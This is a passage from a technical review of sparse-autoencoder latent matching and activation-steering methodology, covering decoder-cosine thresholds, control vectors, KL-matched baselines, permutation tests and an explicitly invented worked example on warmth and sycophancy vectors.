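Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested directly whether matched latents have the same effect on a model's output. Li used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into vectors. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

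Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder vectors or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. In a further check, Li kept every decoder vector but exchanged the encoder weights between latents. All the matched pairs then had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed.

The same error can be computed at the layer where the SAE operates, without running the rest of the network:

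error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the overall strength of the second latent divided by that of the first. If r and ρ are both 1 and c is 0.7, the error is 0.6. Choosing the best r lowers it only to 0.51. The error can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87, so latents that barely meet the usual threshold cannot make nearly the same change at that layer.

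Stricter cosine thresholds worked well on new cases, though they needed the encoder vectors as well as the decoder vectors. Li used a separate set of SAEs to choose a minimum cosine of 0.96 for the decoder vectors and 0.71 for the encoder vectors, then fixed both before testing the three main settings. The rule misclassified at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting, whereas always guessing the more common outcome would have misclassified at least 12%.

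Predicting from the error at the layer lowered the maximum to 1.3%, but Li added that rule after scoring the main comparisons. In two of the three settings, only one layer of the encoder followed the ablation, so little later computation could change the relation between the two effects. A language model with dozens of later layers would be a harder test.

### Finding which latents affect which

Droste's group instead tested whether the decoder cosine identifies which latents in one part of a model affect those in another. Each candidate consisted of three latents: one in the residual stream before a layer, one in the output of that layer's MLP, and a target in the residual stream after the layer. They ablated the MLP latent on tokens where it and the earlier latent were both active, and counted an effect as strong if the target's average strength changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

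In Pythia-160M, 38,125 of 262,735 candidates had a strong effect. The table shows how well selecting candidates by cosine similarity identifies them. Precision is the share of selected candidates that have a strong effect, and recall is the share of all candidates with a strong effect that are selected.

| Rule for selecting candidates | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Select all | 14.5% | 100% |
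| MLP–target cosine of at least 0.7 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| MLP–target cosine of at least 0.5 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| Either cosine with the target at least 0.7 | Not reported | 12.0% |
| Either cosine with the target at least 0.4 | Not reported | 37.9% |

Strong effects were almost five times as likely when the cosine was high, so a high cosine is useful for finding some examples. But 88.0% of the strong effects had both cosines below 0.7, so a low cosine is no reason to rule out an effect.

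The recall figures apply only to the candidates that remained after heavy filtering. The procedure began with about 199 million triples and kept those that had enough joint activity and met other criteria. The same MLP latent and target can occur in many triples, so 38,125 is not the number of distinct connections between latents.

The definition of a strong effect may be lenient for rare latents. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the formula suggests, a latent that activates with strength 10 on one token in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A change of 0.63, or 6% of its strength when active, would then count as strong.

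Droste and colleagues attribute many of the low-cosine effects to interactions with what was already in the residual stream, but these effects may have a simpler explanation. The layer adds the MLP's output directly to the stream that the target's encoder takes as input, so ablating an MLP latent with strength h and decoder vector d changes the target's score, before the SAE selects which latents to keep, by −h(w · d), where w is the target's encoder vector. The decoder cosine uses the target's decoder vector instead of w, so it can be low even when w · d is large. Since w · d can also be computed from the weights alone, it would be a better baseline for judging how much the interactions explain.

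The result for Gemma 3 4B was weaker. The researchers ablated only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 candidates and found 12,139 strong effects, of which 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7. When they ranked candidates by the cosine between the MLP latent and the target, the top 30,000 included 68.2% of those strong effects, compared with only 13.8% when they used the earlier residual-stream latent's cosine with the target. Most of the remaining candidates were never ablated, so these figures do not give the recall for all strong effects in Gemma, but they suggest that the very low recall in Pythia may not carry over to other models and SAEs.

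### Recovering known features

In a real language model, nobody knows the correct set of features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* avoids this problem by using a toy model with 32 known features but only eight activation dimensions. After training, the model represented 22 of the features and dropped the other ten. The paper trained SAEs with 128 latents on the activations and counted a feature as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with some decoder vector. It then presented each feature on its own and ablated the matching latent.

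A good SAE, with four latents active at a time, recovered all 22 features, but two of the matching latents were never active when their feature was present. A deliberately poor SAE, with 13 latents active at a time, recovered 18 features, and three of its matching latents were never active when their feature was present. The decoder vectors of these five latents all had cosine similarities of at least 0.986 with the features they matched.

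The paper's abstract gives a much higher failure rate, up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 threshold. That figure counts all 22 best matches in an earlier run of the poor SAE, 17 of which were never active. Only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90, so the other 16 did not pass the threshold.

The five failures in the later run have the same cause. The toy model had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, with cosines close to −1. The SAE learned one latent for each pair, and because activation strengths cannot be negative, that latent was active for only one of the two features. Taking the absolute value of the cosine made the latent look like a match for both. A signed cosine would have rejected all five matches, so the failures are evidence against ignoring the sign more than against using the cosine.

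Ignoring the sign also caused an error in the steering test. The original code always increased the matched latent's strength, even when its decoder vector pointed away from the feature. In a test case, this pushed the output below zero, and because the toy model sets negative outputs to zero, the measured effect was exactly zero. With the sign corrected, steering worked for all five features whose latents were never active, and in one case it changed the intended feature about 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. A latent that is useless for detecting a feature can therefore still supply a good direction for steering it.

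Among the matches whose latents were active, the cosine better predicted how specifically ablation affected the intended feature in the good SAE than in the poor one. Its correlation with the logarithm of that specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one. Both figures come from about 20 matches and a single training run, so the difference is only suggestive.

### Decomposing a steering vector

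Researchers may also use an SAE to explain a steering vector by running the vector through the encoder and reading the labels of the latents that activate. The explanation can be badly wrong even if the SAE is good, because the SAE was trained to reconstruct activations and a steering vector is usually a difference between activations.

Suppose an SAE subtracts (10, 10) from its input. One latent then reads the first entry of the result, and another reads the second. The average activation is (13, 11) for polite text and (11, 14) for rude text. If we treat each average as a single activation, the latents have strengths of 3 and 1 for polite text and 1 and 4 for rude text. The steering vector is (13, 11) − (11, 14) = (2, −3). If we run this vector through the encoder, subtracting (10, 10) gives (−8, −13), so neither latent is active.

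Leaving out the subtraction gives strengths of 2 and 0. These are still misleading, because the largest change from rude to polite text is a reduction in the second latent, and the SAE cannot represent a reduction with a negative strength. If the dictionary included a latent with the decoder vector (0, −1), that latent might become active instead, and its label would describe something that neither text contains.

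Encoding the positive and negative examples separately and subtracting the average strengths is better. In the example, this gives the correct decomposition, 2 and −3. In general, the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its difference in strength, equals the steering vector except for the difference between the two sets' average reconstruction errors. Papers should report that remainder too, since it may contain the part that changes the behaviour. This method can't be used for a steering vector found by training, which has no positive and negative examples.

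Ranking latents by the cosine between their decoder vectors and the steering vector avoids the encoder, but the same latent can rank first for unrelated concepts. The audit also computed difference-in-means directions for 83 concepts in GPT-2 and found the nearest latent to each in a public SAE. One latent was nearest for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with absolute cosines of 0.30 to 0.70. If a steering vector for legal language is closest to that latent, we learn little about legal language from the match. Each direction came from only eight positive and eight negative prompts, so noise or a component common to the prompts may have contributed to this overlap.

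Even an accurate decomposition does not show which parts of the vector change the output. Steering with each latent's contribution alone, and then with the vector minus that contribution, would identify them. The labels also depend on the SAE, so if the explanation is sound, a second SAE trained with a different seed should lead to a similar one.

### Using decoder cosine as a filter

Decoder cosine is most useful when there are too many pairs to test by other means. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents each have about 17 billion pairs between them, and matching leaves at most one candidate for each latent. Matching should use the signed cosine, with a threshold that depends on the use. A threshold of 0.7 is reasonable for estimating how many latents roughly recur between runs. For replacing one latent with another in an intervention, a threshold near Li's 0.96 and a check of the encoder vectors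 are a better starting point.

The researcher should next run both SAEs on text relevant to the claim and compute the activation similarity of the remaining pairs. This takes one pass through the model up to the layer in question, and it removes pairs that are rarely active together. For the pairs that a conclusion depends on, the researcher should then ablate each latent on the same inputs and compare the direction and size of the output changes.

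This procedure works for finding latents that do the same thing, but not for finding everything that affects a given latent. In Pythia, filtering by decoder cosine would have discarded most of the strong effects before testing. For that second search, it is better to choose candidates by joint activity or by the product w · d, and to ablate a random sample of the rejected pairs to estimate how many effects the filter misses.

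## Controls that test whether geometry predicts behaviour

If adding v_A, the steering vector for behaviour A, changes behaviour B, that alone doesn't show that the cosine between v_A and v_B predicted the change. Almost any strong vector changes some behaviour, and B may be especially easy to change. A fair test has to rule out both explanations.

### The procedure in order

The steps below apply once the cosine between two vectors is above the baseline for unrelated pairs and split-half cosines have shown that neither vector is mostly noise.

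1. Write down the prediction and the measure before steering. The note should say which behaviour will change, in which direction, by how much and on which prompts, and which version of the cosine predicts it. Whitening the vectors or choosing another layer gives many versions, and one of them will usually fit the results by luck. Sadeghi and Becker fixed a rule of this kind. An intermediate direction counted as a better steering vector than the difference in means only if they chose it on one part of the held-out data and it then steered at least 10% better on another part, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. If a result holds only for a version chosen after seeing the effects, the test has failed.

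2. Confirm that each vector changes its own behaviour. If v_B does not change B, its cosine with v_A is not informative about B. In addition to this check, Ong and colleagues rejected any vector that significantly changed its behaviour in the wrong direction on any set of prompts.

3. Steer at matched strength, with both signs, from A to B and from B to A. Unequal strengths would make the more strongly applied vector look more closely related to everything. Subtracting the vector should reverse the effect. If adding it changes B by 9 points and subtracting it changes B by 5 points in the same direction, only 2 points depend on the sign (half the difference), and the other 7 come from disturbing the model. The strength must also leave the text intact. Ong's group accepted only strengths at which the text was not repetitive and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the unsteered model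 finds it, rose by at most 20%.

4. Compare the effect with those of control directions. If the controls change B about as much as v_A does, the effect is not specific to v_A.

5. Compare the cosine with cheap predictors. The most important is how much B changes on average under other steering vectors. Another is output length. Ong's group multiplied how much each vector lengthened the replies by how strongly each behaviour's score depended on length, and this explained 11 to 19% of the variation in side effects. The best version of the cosine explained 19 to 23%, although the length figures were not held-out predictions. A third is the similarity between the written descriptions of the behaviours, which did poorly, with rank correlations of at most 0.10. If the cosine adds nothing to these predictors, it is not useful.

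6. Test on behaviours and models that had no part in choosing the measure. A bad sign is that the best version of the cosine changes from model to model, as it did for Ong's group.

7. Change the answer format, then repeat the test in free text. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the average standardized effect of steering, relative to five random vectors of equal length, was 4.94 with the original encoding of the answers and about zero with the encoding reversed. This could happen if a vector promotes an answer's label about as strongly as its meaning, so that the two cancel after the reversal. An effect that disappears in this way is not a change in the behaviour.

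Steering can also give different results in free text than in multiple choice. *How Far Can You Steer?* had a language model rate replies from 0 to 4 on three behaviours, with 24 prompts for each. Sycophancy rose as expected, from 1.35 with the vector subtracted to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with it added. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered refusal from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered refusal slightly, to 2.51. Adding or subtracting the hallucination vector raised hallucination from 1.86 to about 2.08, so this intervention disturbed the model without controlling the behaviour.

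### Three control directions

A random vector of the same length as v_A tests whether the size of the intervention alone is enough to cause the effect. In thousands of dimensions, such a vector is nearly perpendicular to v_A. This control does not rule out that v_A disrupts the model more than most vectors of its length.

A vector from shuffled labels tests whether any vector built from the same examples would work. For each pair of examples, the researcher flips a coin to decide which one counts as positive, averages the differences, and rescales the result to the length of v_A. The texts, the layer and the averaging stay the same, but the labels no longer match the behaviour.

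The third control is a random vector that disturbs unrelated outputs as much as v_A does. The usual measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities p without steering and q with it:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

The sum is over all tokens y, and the divergence is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and steering changes these to 0.71 and 0.29, the divergence is about 0.10 nats. For a small step αv, the divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes αJv across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. Doubling the strength α therefore roughly quadruples the divergence.

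The researcher measures the average divergence that v_A causes on prompts unrelated to B, then scales each random vector until it causes the same average divergence on those prompts. This tests whether v_A changes B only because it disrupts the model's behaviour in general. The vectors are matched only for text similar to the prompts used to scale them.

*How Far Can You Steer?* applies all three controls to its steering vectors. It first chose layers and strengths on validation questions, allowing accuracy on three general benchmarks to fall by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. It then fixed the resulting 109 distinct settings and tested them on new questions. There, the real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), nearly the same as the 0.125 found on the validation questions. The table compares this increase with the results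 for 20 control vectors of each kind per setting, pooled across the four models.

| Control | Average gain | Settings where the real vector exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, matched KL divergence | 0.003 | 84% |

The averages are good evidence that the real vectors have an effect of their own, but they make the controls look weaker than they are. A control vector is as likely to point one way as the other, so large gains and large losses cancel out. The last column avoids this problem, though with 20 vectors the 97.5th percentile is close to the highest value, so it is imprecise. In more than a quarter of the settings, including 15 of the 32 for Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of the 20 shuffled vectors did as well as the real one.

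### Why shuffled vectors can work

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3 14B away from sycophancy with a difference-in-means vector and measured the change in the logit difference between two answers to 128 questions. They compared this vector with 320 vectors of each of three kinds, including random vectors restricted to the eight principal components with the most variance. They scaled every vector to cause a divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 nats on neutral prompts. Adding the difference-in-means vector changed the logit difference by 4.23, and subtracting the vector changed it by −3.90.

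| Control | Standard deviation of its cosine with the real vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of the effect | Vectors that matched or exceeded the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within eight components | 0.34 | 8% | 3.84 | 0 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.58 | 25% | 4.12 | 4 |

The four shuffled vectors that did as well as the real one had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so these controls were partial copies of the real vector.

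Suppose 100 pairs have differences of length 1, each with a cosine of 0.6 with their average. That average is the real vector, and its length is 0.6. After shuffling, each difference contributes either 0.6 or −0.6 along the real direction, and these contributions typically average to about 0.06 from zero. The other parts of the differences also mostly cancel, so the shuffled vector has a length of about 0.1. Its cosine with the real vector is therefore typically about 0.6 in size (0.06/0.1) and can be positive or negative. Rescaling the shuffled vector to full strength makes it an effective steering vector.

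In general, Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

A = √(mean of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(mean of ‖dᵢ‖²)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the real direction at length 1. The number of pairs cancels, so more examples do not fix the problem. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models, the standard deviation was between 0.44 and 0.92. The control is weakest where the examples agree most closely in direction, which is also where steering tends to be reliable.

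A vector that fails to beat shuffled controls may therefore still be specific. Luo and colleagues kept their test's negative result because they had set the threshold beforehand. They recommend publishing A and the cosines of the shuffled vectors alongside any such result, since both can be computed from the stored activations alone.

They also used the 960 control vectors to examine how the effect depends on the cosine with the real vector:

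| Average cosine with the real vector | Effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

Among the shuffled vectors, cosine and steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.94, one of the clearest relations between an angle and a behaviour in this literature. But the effect was far from proportional to the cosine. A vector with a cosine of 0.30 produced almost three quarters of the full effect, so successful steering isn't enough to identify the direction precisely. Even perpendicular vectors produced 29% of the full effect, perhaps because any disturbance lowers the model's confidence in the sycophantic answer. Researchers should subtract that share before attributing the rest to the direction.

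The table covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results. The bins also mix the three kinds of control, which differ in more than their cosines. The real vector's cosine with the gradient of the measured score was 0.15, which is far above chance in a space of this size but low enough to support the view that a steering vector is a poor substitute for the gradient.

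A negative result also needs evidence that the test can be passed. Luo's full test required a vector to beat all three controls, both on average and on the questions where it worked worst. A vector for switching from English to French passed in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### Whether the vector changes what its name suggests

None of the three controls tests whether a vector called "truthfulness" makes a model truthful. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, note that few evaluations look for unintended changes in behaviours close to the target. A good way to find them is to include cases where the correct response is the opposite of the target behaviour.

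Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who had the fact wrong and one with a user who had it right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, so the vector probably made the model oppose the user whether the user was right or wrong. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar check to reasoning errors by testing the intervention on rules the model already applies correctly, and finds that an apparent repair is often a general bias towards one label.

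Luo's group then had three people rate short free-text replies about the same facts. Steering raised the share of correct replies to mistaken users by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, without a clear loss when the user was right. In Qwen3 14B the gain was only 1.6 points, and the data are compatible with a loss. Qwen had passed the version of the test based on answer choices, while DeepSeek had failed it. The automatic judge agreed too poorly with the raters to replace them, with an F1 score of 0.56 against the required 0.80.

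### Pairs that share a vector

The 42 ordered pairs among seven behaviours are not independent, because they all come from the same seven vectors. Cosine is symmetric, so there are only 21 different cosines, and one unusual vector affects 12 of the 42 pairs.

Suppose an invented dataset has steering vectors for seven behaviours. The vector for verbosity has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the other six, and all other cosines are 0.1. Steering verbosity changes every other behaviour by 6 points, steering any other behaviour changes verbosity by 6 points, and all remaining effects are 1 point. Cosine and effect then correlate perfectly across the 42 ordered pairs. If we treat the pairs as independent and shuffle the 42 effects, only about one arrangement in 11 billion gives as strong a correlation. But the correlation arises because the behaviour with unusual cosines is also the one with unusual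 effects, and the chance of that coincidence is one in seven.

Permuting the behaviour names gives the correct p-value because it moves all of a vector's cosines together. The correlation is still perfect in the 720 of 5,040 assignments where verbosity keeps its own vector, so the p-value is 720/5,040, or 0.14.

If the same behaviours recur in several models and layers, each reassignment must apply to all of those models and layers at once, as in *How Far Can You Steer?*. The correlation in that paper has a p-value of 0.0002, but treating its 1,176 measurements as independent would give a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. The correlation should also be computed within each model and layer before averaging, since pooling data across them can reverse its sign.

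With four behaviours, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/24, or 0.042, however many models and prompts the study includes. With five, it can be as low as 0.008.

Held-out tests have the same problem. If a researcher holds out only the effect of A on B, the remaining 41 pairs still include the effect of B on A, which has the same cosine, and 20 more pairs that involve A or B. A predictor that can learn how easily B changes will then seem to generalize. Holding out a whole behaviour, as Ong and colleagues did, removes all 12 of its pairs and leaves 30 for fitting. To claim that a measure works in new models, a researcher has to hold out whole models too.

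### An invented case from start to finish

This case and all its numbers are invented. A researcher has two steering vectors for an open model with 8 billion parameters, one for a warm tone and one for agreeing with the user. Their cosine similarity is 0.6, and the researcher suspects that making the model warmer will make it accept more false claims.

The cosine of 0.6 between the warmth and agreement vectors passes the geometric checks. It is higher than the cosine for most pairs of behaviours. Among 21 other behaviours, with vectors built in the same way, the 210 pairs have an average cosine of 0.35, and only two pairs reach 0.6. The split-half cosines are 0.80 for warmth and 0.72 for agreement, which implies a noise ceiling of about 0.86 for vectors computed from all the examples. The true cosine is therefore probably near 0.6/0.86, or 0.70, so the two directions are not the same.

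The researcher writes down a prediction for each vector, to be tested at a divergence of 0.1 nats on neutral text. Adding the warmth vector should raise the share of false claims the model accepts by at least 5 percentage points, and should raise it more than 95% of the control vectors of each kind do. Adding the agreement vector should raise the warmth rating by at least 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Subtracting either vector should have the opposite effect.

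Both vectors change their own behaviour. The warmth rating is 2.9 without steering, 3.8 with the warmth vector added and 2.1 with it subtracted. The model accepts 30% of false claims without steering, 52% with the agreement vector added and 14% with it subtracted. The effects of the warmth vector and the controls on false claims are as follows:

| Vector | Change in false claims accepted, in percentage points |
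|---|---|
| Warmth, added | +11 |
| Warmth, subtracted | −6 |
| 100 random vectors, equal length | Average 0, 95th percentile +3 |
| 100 vectors from shuffled labels | Average +1, 95th percentile +8 |
| 100 random vectors, matched KL divergence | Average +3, 95th percentile +7 |

The warmth vector passes these controls. The part of its effect that depends on the sign is 8.5 points, half the difference between +11 and −6. The average of the two is 2.5 points, close to the 3 points that random vectors cause at the same divergence. The shuffled vectors with the largest effects have cosines above 0.8 with the warmth vector, so their effects are not a reason to doubt the result.

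The prediction fails in the other direction. Adding the agreement vector raises the warmth rating only from 2.9 to 3.0, and subtracting it leaves the rating at 2.9.

Comparisons with simpler predictors also weaken the case that the cosine predicts behaviour. At the same divergence, the 21 other vectors change the acceptance of false claims by an average of 7 points in either direction, and six of them change it by 11 points or more. Four of those six have below-average cosines with the agreement vector. Across all 21, the rank correlation between cosine and effect is 0.2, and randomly shuffling the vector names produces a correlation at least that large 19% of the time. Response length probably doesn't explain the warmth vector's effect, since the model answers with a single letter.

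In free text, the model endorses the user's false claim in 22% of 200 replies without steering and 27% of 200 replies when steered with the warmth vector. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to +13 points. In a second model, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.55, but steering towards warmth raises acceptance of false claims by only 2 points, well within the range of the controls.

Steering the first model towards warmth makes it accept more false claims when it chooses between fixed answers. The cosine was a reason to test for this effect, but the results don't support using it to predict such effects. Predictions based on it were wrong for the reverse effect and for the second model, and it barely separated the vectors that changed agreement from those that didn't. It is still unclear whether the side effect occurs in conversation, and the next step would be to collect a larger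 sample of replies.

### Cost, and when a cosine is enough

Measuring every side effect takes a lot of compute. Ong and colleagues needed about 8.6 million scores from the judge for each model. By their figures, each of the six prompt sets took 12 to 17 GPU-hours to generate and about 18 to score, which comes to roughly 200 GPU-hours per model.

Testing a single claim takes much less compute. Two vectors with both signs, plus 20 controls of each kind for each vector, make 124 conditions. With 100 multiple-choice questions, that is 12,400 short runs, which one GPU can complete in an afternoon for a model with a few billion parameters. Having people rate free-text answers costs more, but it is needed only for effects that pass the earlier steps.

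Researchers can use cosines to choose which pairs to test first, provided that they then test them and that missing an effect does little harm. A cosine can also suggest the sign of an effect that is already known to be large. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest cosines in Ong's data, the predicted sign was right in 89 to 95% of the cases where the effect turned out to be among the largest, though the cosine could not identify those cases beforehand.

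A low cosine between two directions is not enough to rule out a side effect of steering, so a researcher who skips low-cosine pairs should test a random sample of them. If none of 30 independent pairs shows a large effect, the share of skipped pairs that would show one could still be about 10%. Even a much lower rate would matter for refusals of dangerous requests, so researchers should always measure the effect of steering on those refusals directly.

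### What each result permits

Even a successful intervention supports only a limited claim about how a model represents a concept. Cho and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence about their direction for correct answers. Steering showed that the direction contributes to the output, and erasing it reduced detection to chance, which showed that detection depends on it. Neither result shows how many dimensions are involved, so they also swapped parts of the activations between correct and incorrect answers, varying the number of dimensions. They found that at most five dimensions carried the effect in the five models tested.

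*Behavior Is Not Representation* compares steering vectors with sparse autoencoder features for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour, which came from gradient-based training, were nearly perpendicular to the features for the same concepts. The features may describe the concepts poorly, but a strong effect on behaviour is clearly not evidence that a vector matches the features.

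| Evidence | What one may claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A high cosine | These two vectors are close at this layer | Whether unrelated vectors are just as close |
| A cosine above that of unrelated pairs built in the same way | The vectors are closer than chance would explain | Any effect on behaviour |
| A vector changes its own behaviour more than the controls do | The vector steers this behaviour at this strength | Whether the model itself uses this direction |
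| Steering A changes B more than the controls do, and reverses with the sign | Steering A has this side effect on this test | The effect of B on A, and whether the cosine predicts side effects |
| Cosines correlate with effects when behaviour labels are permuted | The cosine carries information about side effects among these behaviours | Whether it predicts new ones |
| Cosines predict effects on held-out behaviours and improve on cheap predictors | The cosine is a useful forecast for similar behaviours in this model | Other models and free text |
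| The forecast also works in held-out models and in free text | The cosine can guide decisions for models and behaviours like those tested | Much larger models, other ways of building vectors, and rare but serious failures |
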